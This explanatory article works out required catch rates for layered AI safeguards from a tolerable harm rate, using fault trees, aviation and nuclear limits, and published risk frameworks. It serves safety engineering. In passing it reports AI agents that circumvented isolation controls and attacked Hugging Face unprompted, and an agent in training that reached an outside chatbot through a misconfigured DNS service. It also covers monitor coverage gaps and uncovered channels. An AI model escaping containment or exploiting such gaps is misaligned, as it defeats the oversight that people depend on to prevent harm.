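# Turning a Tolerable Harm Rate into Required Catch Rates for AI Safeguards

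## One harm limit and several imperfect safeguards

Organisations that deploy AI systems use several safeguards against serious harm. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers that block dangerous text or actions, monitor what the model does, and have people review doubtful cases. Each safeguard fails some of the time, but a deployer can still set a tolerable harm rate for the whole deployment, which is the highest expected frequency of a defined harm that it will accept. It must then work out how good each safeguard has to be to keep the deployment within that limit.

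In a hypothetical example, a company runs a fleet of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running code, sending messages and using other software. The fleet takes 100 million actions a year. Without safeguards, 1 action in 100,000 would be seriously harmful, or 1,000 a year. One in ten harmful actions that get through leads to a severe incident, and the company will accept 0.1 severe incidents a year, or one a decade. It can therefore let through 1 harmful action a year, or 1 in 1,000. This limit applies to all the safeguards combined, but the engineers who build the classifier need to know what share of harmful actions it must catch.

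### What each safeguard does

In refusal training, the developer trains the model before deployment to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful actions. This safeguard is part of the model itself and works by preventing harmful output. If a user finds a wording that the model does not decline, refusal training offers no further protection.

Classifiers are separate models, often smaller than the main one, that sort text or actions into harmful and harmless. An input classifier checks the user's request before the main model answers it. An output classifier checks the main model's answer or proposed action before it takes effect. Both can block what they check, but the input classifier checks only the request, so it can't detect harm that emerges later in a long task.

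A monitor examines the record of what the model has done, often over many steps and sometimes including the model's written reasoning. It can only detect a problem, so preventing harm depends on how quickly a person or an automatic rule halts the work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the company's safeguards, describes a case on 20 September in which an agent in training at OpenAI sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS service (the internet's address directory). The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it 3 minutes later, but the work stopped only after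 two and a half hours. That response would count as a catch for a harm that takes a day to unfold but as a miss for one that takes a minute, however prompt the alert. A monitor and the people who respond to it therefore make up one stage, which works only if both parts do.

In human review, a person judges individual cases, usually those that a classifier or monitor escalates to them instead of allowing or blocking. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding tool Codex to work with Auto-Review, which picks out operations that look risky and hands them back to the user. A reviewer can block an action before it takes effect but can only detect it afterwards, and never sees the cases that the classifier or monitor allowed.

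### Counting demands and misses

Engineers who design protective equipment use the term "demand" for an occasion on which harm would follow unless a safeguard stopped it. For example, a relief valve faces a demand when the pressure in its vessel gets too high. The fleet faces 1,000 demands a year. The other quantities are all shares of demands or of traffic. Each row of the table is independent of the others and uses figures chosen for easy arithmetic.

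| Quantity | Definition | Illustration from the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of the demands reaching a safeguard that it stops (for refusal training, the share it prevents) | 200 demands reach the output classifier and it blocks 180: 90% |
| Miss rate | One minus the catch rate | The other 20 of the 200 get past: 10% |
| Joint miss rate | Share of demands that pass every safeguard | 5 of the year's 1,000 demands meet no effective barrier: 0.5% |
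| Coverage | Share of traffic that a safeguard sees at all | The monitor receives 95 million of the 100 million actions: 95% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases that a safeguard flags or blocks | The classifier flags 100,000 of nearly 100 million harmless actions: 0.1% |

Most mistakes with these figures are about the denominator. The 180 demands that the classifier blocks are 90% of those that reach it and 18% of the year's total, so anyone setting a requirement has to say which share they mean. Refusal training needs particular care because it can be counted twice. The fleet's 1,000 demands are an estimate of what the model would do without that training. A company that instead counts the harmful actions its finished model attempts has already included the benefit of refusal training, and can't count it again as a catch rate. The same is true of what the Frontier Model Forum,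 an industry body, calls capability limitation, which includes measures such as filtering the training data so that the model never acquires dangerous knowledge. These measures reduce the number of demands, and a deployer should count that benefit only once.

Catch rate and false-alarm rate are separate properties, although they often move together. Most classifiers produce a score, and lowering the score at which they block something raises both rates. A better classifier can improve one rate without changing the other. OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which gives human reviewers a score to work from, flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). This result doesn't give the catch rate, because the classifier could have caught nearly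 all the abusive images in the test or only half of them. Calculating the rate would also require a count of the ones it missed.

False alarms matter to the harm limit because they use up reviewers' attention. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the fleet's classifier produces about 100,000 false flags a year and at most 1,000 true ones, even if it catches every demand, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is real.

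### When the model is the source of the demand

A demand can come from the model itself as well as from a user with bad intentions. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with some safeguards deliberately reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, and they reached it by circumventing the controls meant to isolate them.

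AI control uses safeguards meant to keep a deployment safe even if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Refusal training is a property of the model under suspicion, so a strict control analysis does not count it. If refusal training prevents 80% of the fleet's 1,000 demands a year, the other safeguards face 200 and may miss 1 in 200. When it is not counted, they face all 1,000 and may miss only 1 in 1,000. Input classifiers also lose much of their value, because the model can initiate a harmful action after an innocent request. That leaves output classifiers, monitors, people, and limits on what the model can reach.

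### A layered deployment at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to tighten its requirements for training, testing and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the result and names four layers of protection. Alignment, which includes refusal training, makes the model behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing restricts the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards check requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring detects abnormal behaviour so that someone can intervene. If one layer fails, another should prevent the damage, reduce it or raise an alert.

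EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI changes its mix of safeguards as a model moves from research to employee use and then to public release, and that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. In research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring, which is close to the control assumption in practice. Models at that stage may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains, and the company's stated view is that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. OpenAI trains these models offline, behind three nested barriers: a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary around the whole computing cluster.

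Employees then use the model outside that enclosure, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Containment can do less there, so OpenAI relies on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, it relies on alignment, classifiers and investigations, in which AI agents and people search for harmful users, sometimes across several accounts. An investigation may prevent a user's next attempt, but it comes too late to stop the request that prompted it.

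According to EconoTimes, OpenAI monitors its frontier models (its most capable ones) in most internal and external uses, and in all internal uses that involve tools. Overall coverage is therefore below 100%, and the size of the gap matters a great deal in any calculation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several levels of monitoring: probes on the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. If an alert has to pass through several of these levels before anyone halts the work, those levels form one stage, and a deployer who counted each as a separate barrier would overstate the protection.

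### From layers to numbers

Layering safeguards is an old idea in hazardous industries. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) traces it through nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants, where the principle is that a designer should never depend on a single layer, however robust. Engineers in those industries have also long set a limit on accidents for the whole plant or aircraft and derived from it how often each protective component may fail.

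AI developers have adopted layered safeguards more readily than the practice of deriving required catch rates from a tolerable harm rate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues judge in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the application of risk management, system safety and reliability engineering to frontier AI "remains comparatively limited". This is partly because these methods are hard to apply to AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats structured, evidence-based safety arguments as a goal to work towards, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

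The simplest form of the derivation multiplies miss rates. Suppose the fleet has an output classifier that misses 10% of demands, and a monitor, with staff ready to act on its alerts, that also misses 10%. Of 1,000 demands, 100 pass the classifier. The monitor misses 10% of those 100, which leaves 10, so the joint miss rate is 1%. In general, for safeguards with miss rates m₁, m₂, …, mₙ:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

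Adding human review that misses 10% of what reaches it would bring the figure to 0.1%, exactly what the fleet's limit allows. Three safeguards that each catch 90% would then together catch 99.9%. This calculation requires full coverage, independent misses and stable miss rates, and a deployment can fall short on any of them.

Full coverage means that every safeguard applies to every demand. Suppose 5% of the fleet's actions run through a channel that neither the classifier nor the monitor covers, and that demands are spread evenly over the traffic. Then 50 of the 1,000 demands pass unchecked, and 9 or 10 of the other 950 also get through. The joint miss rate is about 6% instead of 1%, and improving the classifier or the monitor cannot bring it below 5%. The assumption of an even spread is optimistic, because an attacker who learns of the uncovered channel will use it.

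Two safeguards are independent if a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of missing. Independence therefore requires the monitor's 10% miss rate to hold for the 100 demands that got past the classifier, which are likely to include the best-disguised ones. If the monitor misses half of them, the joint miss rate is 5%. If it misses them all, the joint rate is 10% and the monitor has added nothing, even though it catches 90% of demands when tested alone. Ee and colleagues describe a January 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the aircraft's break-up defeated two more, and a single low-voltage switch prevented detonation. Multiplying four small failure probabilities would have badly underestimated the danger, because one crash disabled three of the mechanisms.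 How often AI safeguards fail together in this way has to be measured.

The miss rates must also be the same in use as in testing. If the classifier's miss rate rises from 10% in testing to 30% on an unfamiliar kind of task, the joint miss rate on that task triples to 3%. New models introduce such tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company gave some staff a model trained to work for long periods, it saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had not caught, and it paused access. A miss rate calculated from those tests would not have included the new failures.

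## Setting the tolerable harm rate and the overall miss rate it allows

Whether a joint miss rate of 1% or 0.1% is low enough depends on how much harm is acceptable, which someone has to decide. The fleet's company has set its limit at 0.1 severe incidents a year. To calculate with that limit, it must also define a severe incident and decide whether the limit applies to a year or to an amount of use, and which deployments share it.

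The definition has to be precise enough that two people looking at the same event would agree on whether it counts. The company might choose any loss of more than $1 million to someone outside the company. It also needs a rule for counting incidents. If one agent deletes fifty customers' databases in an afternoon, the company could record one incident, which uses up ten years of its limit, or fifty incidents, which use up five hundred years.

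At 100 million actions a year, a limit of 0.1 severe incidents a year is the same as a limit of one per billion actions. If the fleet grows to a billion actions a year and the share of harmful ones stays the same, the per-action limit would allow one severe incident a year, and the safeguards could keep the same miss rate. The yearly limit would still allow only one a decade, so the miss rate would have to be ten times lower. People who might suffer the harm have reason to prefer the yearly limit, because they care about how often incidents happen.

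Limits also add up across deployments. A company with ten such fleets, each allowed 0.1 severe incidents a year, should expect one a year overall. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, and argues that regulators should set it through a democratically legitimate process. It recommends that each developer set and document its own until regulators do. If twenty developers each choose a defensible limit, the total could still be higher than anyone would have chosen.

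A tolerable harm rate is an average. If severe incidents occur independently at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one is about 9.5% in any year and about 63% over ten years.

### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and other industries

AI researchers often cite aviation's figure of one in a billion. It comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft. The guidance grades "failure conditions", such as a total loss of hydraulic power, by their effects and sets a probability limit for each grade.

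| Grade | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

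The last limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. British regulators derived it when they certified Concorde. They took the severe accident rate to be about 1 in a million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of 1 in 10 million for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a combined total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 1 in a billion flight hours.

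Campos and colleagues describe one in a billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 aircraft years, as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but they overlook that this limit applies to each failure condition separately. With 100 failure conditions, each at that limit, the total would be a hundred times higher, or one in about 1,140 aircraft years. The FAA also states that its values are not goals for the accident rate. An AI company that adopted one in a billion for its whole deployment would be using a limit that aviation applies to a single failure condition.

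The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals in a 1986 policy statement that limits the risk to people who live near a plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents. A plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of dying from cancer due to other causes. What Is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives annual US death rates of about 50 per 100,000 people for accidents and 200 per 100,000 for cancer, so the goals come to roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 per person per year.

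Engineers can't easily design a cooling system to meet a target cancer rate. What Is Nuclear explains that the NRC therefore developed subsidiary goals that take less analysis to check: damage to the reactor core less than once in 10,000 years, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000 years. A joint miss rate serves the same purpose for an AI deployment, because engineers can test safeguards against it without modelling every consequence of a miss. A workable subsidiary goal can't always be developed. The policy statement also proposed studying a limit of 1 in a million per reactor year for any large release, but NRC (1998) records that the agency's staff concluded they could not develop the guideline as proposed.

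Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets two risk limits instead of one. The HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, describes an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The scheme began with nuclear power stations, and the HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it to other industries. Under such a rule, the fleet's company could not stop at 0.1 severe incidents a year if a cheap change to its monitor would halve the figure.

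### Pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control

Campos and colleagues propose turning a risk tolerance for AI into thresholds on two kinds of indicator that developers can measure. A key risk indicator stands in for the danger and usually measures what the model can do. A key control indicator stands in for how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations a month in which users get past them. The developer sets the thresholds in pairs. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own, and if it can't, development stops until it can.

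Their hypothetical example uses Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must maintain a specified level of security so that the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million stays below 1% a year. Once a developer has set any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold, the third follows.

For the fleet, the number of demands can serve as the risk indicator and the joint miss rate as the control indicator. The company can also start from the miss rate its safeguards can achieve and work out how many demands to allow. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards to choose from against the gravest risks, so in practice they often have to take the safeguards as given and limit the model's capabilities. If the fleet's safeguards could not get the joint miss rate below 1%, the company would have to cut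 demands from 1,000 a year to 100, perhaps by withdrawing the agents from their riskiest tasks.

Combining all the safeguards into one control indicator also lets a developer decide how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it. Connecting a benchmark score to real-world harm is harder. Campos and colleagues would ask experts to estimate each step between the two, but they acknowledge that these links are hard to establish with current methods.

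### What AI companies have published

None of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by late 2025 had stated a limit that an engineer could use in this way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, or set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get past the model's refusals).

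Several companies described the harm without saying how often they would accept it. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, so the risk they accept can depend on the rest of the industry.

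The percentages warrant some caution. Three of the graders, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, helped write the framework behind the criteria, so a low score partly reflects how far a company's policy departs from their own proposal. Stelling and colleagues graded published commitments, and a company may do more or less in private than it has promised. Anthropic also issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed. But anyone can check whether a document contains a probability, and the answer doesn't depend on how the graders weighted their criteria.

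OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, defines the harm more precisely. Its 2026 definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. This specifies how severe the harm must be and makes the incident the unit to count. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it does not give those levels as a frequency. It decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by making a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. To derive a required catch rate from this definition, a reader would have to supply a tolerable frequency,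 such as one such incident in 10,000 years.

### From the harm limit to the allowed joint miss rate

A company that has a frequency can derive the joint miss rate in two steps. The expected number of harms in a year is the number of demands, times the share that pass every safeguard, times the chance that a demand which gets through causes the harm:

expected harms per year = demands per year × joint miss rate × chance that an unstopped demand causes the harm

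Setting the left-hand side equal to the tolerable harm rate and solving for the joint miss rate gives:

**allowed joint miss rate = tolerable harm rate ÷ (demands per year × chance that an unstopped demand causes the harm)**

With the fleet's 1,000 demands a year, its one-in-ten chance of a severe incident and its limit of 0.1 a year, the formula gives:

0.1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.001

Together, the safeguards must therefore catch 99.9% of demands. If the formula gives 1 or more, the deployment would stay within its limit without any safeguards.

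The formula holds even when demands are not independent, such as when harmful actions come in bursts, because averages still add up. But its last term, the chance that an unstopped demand causes a severe incident, must describe the demands that get through. Suppose skilled attackers account for 100 of the fleet's 1,000 demands, and that their unstopped demands cause a severe incident half the time. The other 900 do so about 5.6% of the time, which keeps the overall average at one in ten. If the safeguards miss one demand a year, and that demand is equally likely to come from either group, the company should expect about 0.28 severe incidents a year. That is nearly three times the limit, even though the joint miss rate is exactly on target. A company that suspects this pattern should estimate the chance of harm from the demands its safeguards are most likely to miss.

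The formula also treats the number of demands as fixed, but in the UK AI Security Institute's model of misuse, safeguards change how many attempts people make.

### Estimating the number of demands

A company that already runs a similar fleet can start from its incident logs, but these contain only detected demands. If the logs contain 900 in a year, the true number is 1,000 if detection catches 90% of demands and 2,000 if it catches 45%. The company could estimate how many it missed by having people check a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm. But when detection catches 90% of the fleet's demands, only about 1 in a million of those actions is harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about a million of them to find one.

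Developers can estimate how often a new model will misbehave by replaying old traffic to it before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and one OpenAI model, kept everything up to a chosen user message, and had the next model write the reply. An automated grader then counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic. Across four releases they analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and the predicted rates were generally within two to five times the real ones.

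The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much larger, at about 21-fold. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system, such as tools that behaved differently, and only a small part to changes in what users asked. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Assuming that the previous model's rate would continue was about as accurate as the replay overall, but the replay gave the closer estimate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half.

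This method would be hard to apply to the fleet. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, three times the fleet's demand rate. Their main experiments regenerated a single reply, so they could miss harm that develops over a long task. Because a replay measures the trained model's behaviour, its result also already includes the benefit of refusal training.

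Rare demands are hard to estimate because a few unusual inputs can produce most of them. Suppose 1 in 10,000 instructions makes the fleet's model act harmfully one time in ten, and no other instruction does. The model then acts harmfully on an average of 1 in 100,000 instructions, which is the fleet's demand rate. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen instructions has about a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, in which case the model would appear perfectly safe.

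Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this tail from smaller tests. They first measure each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals so far may still have a p of 1 in 1,000. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the most dangerous queries, the score that only 1 query in n exceeds tends to follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n:

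log(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to a larger n. They can then use a test of 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in 100,000. To estimate demands, a company would need to sum p over all the queries it expects, including those in the forecast tail.

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk over 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes and models in one set of experiments, the share was 72%, and about a third of forecasts were too low. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They did not study what happens when users change their approach in response to the model or start using it for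 new purposes.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses a related problem, estimating the chance of a very rare failure on one fixed input. It uses importance sampling, in which researchers draw outputs from a process that fails more often than the real model and then correct for the difference. If that process is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to produce a particular harmful output, each occurrence of that output counts as a thousandth of an occurrence.

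*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the combined probability of behaviours that no test has shown yet. The bound holds no matter when the developer decides to stop testing. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. The Good–Turing estimator uses the share of animals seen so far whose species has appeared only once. Similarly, if 20 kinds of behaviour each appear only once in 100,000 test runs, the estimated chance that the next run shows something new is 1 in 5,000. Most new behaviours may be harmless, so this figure is a cautious estimate of the unseen demands.

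None of these tests shows how many people will try to misuse a system, so companies have to rely largely on expert judgement for that. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk of an attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Multiplying the first two gives the number of demands per year, so 50 malicious users who each try 20 times a year would produce the fleet's 1,000. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws values from those ranges many thousands of times and calculates the harm for each draw (a Monte Carlo simulation), which gives a spread of possible harm rates.

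*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security experts made estimates for one kind, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They differed far more about quantities, such as the numbers of attackers and attempts, than about the probability of success. This makes it hard to set a required miss rate, which depends on one of those quantities, the number of demands. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

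### How errors in the demand estimate carry through

The allowed joint miss rate is inversely proportional to the number of demands, so a tenfold error in estimating demands produces a tenfold error in the allowed miss rate. The last column of the table shows what happens if the fleet's company plans for 1,000 demands, builds safeguards that miss 1 in 1,000, and then faces a different number of demands.

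| Actual demands per year | Allowed joint miss rate | Required combined catch rate | Severe incidents per year with safeguards that miss 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 |

An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would mean 21,000 demands and about two severe incidents a year, even if every safeguard performed as specified. Errors in the estimated chance that an unstopped demand causes harm have the same effect, and the two errors multiply. If both estimates are three times too low, the harm rate is nine times too high.

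Uncertainty about demand also raises expected harm when the best guess is in the middle of the range. Suppose the company considers 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demands equally likely. The middle value is 1,000, but the average is 3,700 because 10,000 is much further above 1,000 than 100 is below it. With a joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the company should expect 0.37 severe incidents a year. Staying within the limit on average would require a joint miss rate of about 1 in 3,700. Improving the demand estimate can therefore be worth as much as improving the classifier, and may cost less.

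### Separate limits for rare catastrophes

A limit on expected harm can allow a small chance of disaster. Ten $100,000 losses a year have the same expected cost, $1 million, as a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $1 billion. A company that limits only the expected cost would treat the two as equal, although it could recover from the first and might not survive the second. Campos and colleagues describe risk tolerance as probability times severity, which can lead to this problem, but their examples avoid it by limiting the probability of a stated loss.

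Aviation regulators handle the problem by setting a separate limit for each grade of severity. The FAA requires catastrophic failure conditions to be a hundred times rarer than hazardous ones, and a manufacturer can't make up for exceeding one limit by staying well inside another. An AI company can apply the central formula to each grade separately and use the strictest result.

Suppose 1 in 2,000 of the fleet's demands would cause a catastrophe if not stopped. The company could use OpenAI's definition of a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If it accepts one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the allowed joint miss rate is 0.0001 ÷ (1,000 × 0.0005) = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Safeguards that just met the severe-incident limit of 1 in 1,000 would miss five times as many demands as this allows. The company could apply the stricter limit to every demand. If it can identify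 the few kinds of action that could cause a catastrophe, such as commands to a power grid, it could apply the stricter limit only to those and keep 1 in 1,000 for the rest.

The chance of catastrophe is the hardest of these numbers to estimate because a company may never have seen one. The FAA has the same difficulty and does not rely on the calculation alone. Its rules require that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

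## Drawing the safeguards as a fault tree

The fleet's safeguards are together allowed to miss at most 1 demand in 1,000. To check whether they meet that limit, the company has to know which combinations of failures would let a harmful action through. Multiplying the four safeguards' miss rates gives the right answer only if they act as four separate barriers. Safety engineers find the combinations with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and traces it back to the individual failures that could cause it.

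### Events, gates and cut sets

The top event in the diagram is the accident. The analyst writes its immediate causes below it, then the causes of those, and stops at basic events, which are failures simple enough for someone to estimate their probability directly. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives a sticking valve as an example.

Gates connect each event to its causes. Under an AND gate, the event happens only if all the causes occur. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

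AND gate: p₁ × p₂

OR gate: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

When both probabilities are small, the OR formula gives almost the same result as adding them. Two causes at 1% each give 1.99%.

A hospital, for example, loses power if the grid fails and its backup generator doesn't start. The generator doesn't start if its battery is flat or its fuel tank is empty. The top event, the power loss, therefore has an AND gate beneath it, and the generator's failure has an OR gate. A grid failure with a flat battery is enough to cut the power, and so is a grid failure with an empty tank. Engineers call these two combinations of basic events minimal cut sets, because each is sufficient only if all of its events occur.

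Once the analyst has listed the minimal cut sets, a short formula gives the probability of the top event:

**probability of the top event ≈ the sum, over all minimal cut sets, of the product of the probabilities in each**

If the grid fails on 1 day in 100, the battery is flat 2% of the time, and the tank is empty 1% of the time, then the hospital's chance of losing power on a given day is about 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0003. The exact figure is 0.000298. The sum is slightly too high because it counts days when all three fail twice. It can't be too low, as long as the probability of each cut set is right.

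Multiplying probabilities within a cut set requires the failures to be independent. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that generates fault trees from a model of the system and treats faults as independent unless the analyst names a common cause, such as debris from a burst engine that damages several parts at once. The calculations for the fleet assume independence too, although AI safeguards can share causes of failure.

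### Four safeguards in three stages

For the fleet, the top event is that a harmful action takes effect. Its probability per demand is the joint miss rate, so it must not exceed 0.001. Three things must all go wrong for a demand to get that far, which puts an AND gate under the top event:

- Refusal training does not prevent the action.
- The classifier does not block it.
- The monitor and the human reviewer do not stop it.

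The monitor and reviewer share one branch, so the four safeguards form three stages. They share it because the reviewer sees only what the monitor flags. The pair stops a demand only if the monitor flags it and the reviewer then confirms that it is harmful. A mistake by either one lets the demand through, so this branch has an OR gate under it.

Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of the demands that reach it. Of 1,000 demands a year, 100 get past refusal training and 10 of those get past the classifier. The monitor flags 9 of the 10, and the reviewer confirms 8.1 of the 9. That leaves 1.9 harmful actions a year, 1 that the monitor missed and 0.9 that the reviewer wrongly cleared. The joint miss rate is 0.0019, nearly twice the limit. A company that treated the reviewer as a fourth barrier would calculate 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 and wrongly conclude that its miss rate was a tenth of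 the limit.

In general, for a monitor with a reviewer behind it:

stage catch rate = monitor's catch rate × reviewer's catch rate

If the monitor and the reviewer each have a 90% catch rate, the stage as a whole catches 81%. Even a perfect reviewer could not raise the stage above the monitor's 90%. For the stage to reach 90%, each would need a catch rate of about 95%.

Some monitors block the clearest cases themselves and escalate only the doubtful ones. The stage's catch rate is the share blocked automatically plus the share escalated times the reviewer's catch rate. If the fleet's monitor blocked 60% of demands outright and escalated another 30%, and the reviewer confirmed 90% of those, the stage would catch 60% + 27% = 87%. The same monitor and reviewer would catch more than 81% because fewer catches would depend on both. However, the monitor's false alarms would block harmless work without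 anyone checking them.

Human review can act as a separate barrier if reviewers also examine actions that the monitor has passed. A company could require approval for every action of a few dangerous kinds, such as payments above a certain size, but not for every action the fleet takes. Reviewing even 1% of the fleet's actions would mean reading a million a year, and if the company chose them at random, reviewers would see only 1% of the demands that the monitor had missed.

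### Traffic that the safeguards never see

Catch rates usually come from tests in which the safeguard is running, receives every case and has time to respond. A live deployment may not meet those conditions, so its fault tree also needs branches for the safeguard being down, not receiving a case or responding too late. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) makes a similar distinction for outside evaluators, separating the claim that a developer's monitors run everywhere it uses its models internally from the claim that they would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. Evidence that the monitors run everywhere doesn't show that they would detect a rogue deployment, and evidence that they would detect one doesn't show that they run everywhere.

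Suppose an engineering team connects a new tool directly to the fleet's agents, and 1% of actions now bypass both runtime stages, the classifier and the monitor with its reviewer. Refusal training is the only safeguard left for those actions. If demands are spread evenly, 10 of the year's 1,000 arrive this way, and refusal training misses one of them:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

This path alone uses the whole allowance. To stay within the limit, the classifier and monitor would have to make no mistakes on the other 99% of actions.

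The gap is more serious in a control analysis, which assumes that refusal training stops nothing. All 10 demands then get through, which is ten times the allowance, and the bypass becomes a single point of failure, a fault that can cause the harm by itself. According to McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers usually design systems to have no such point.

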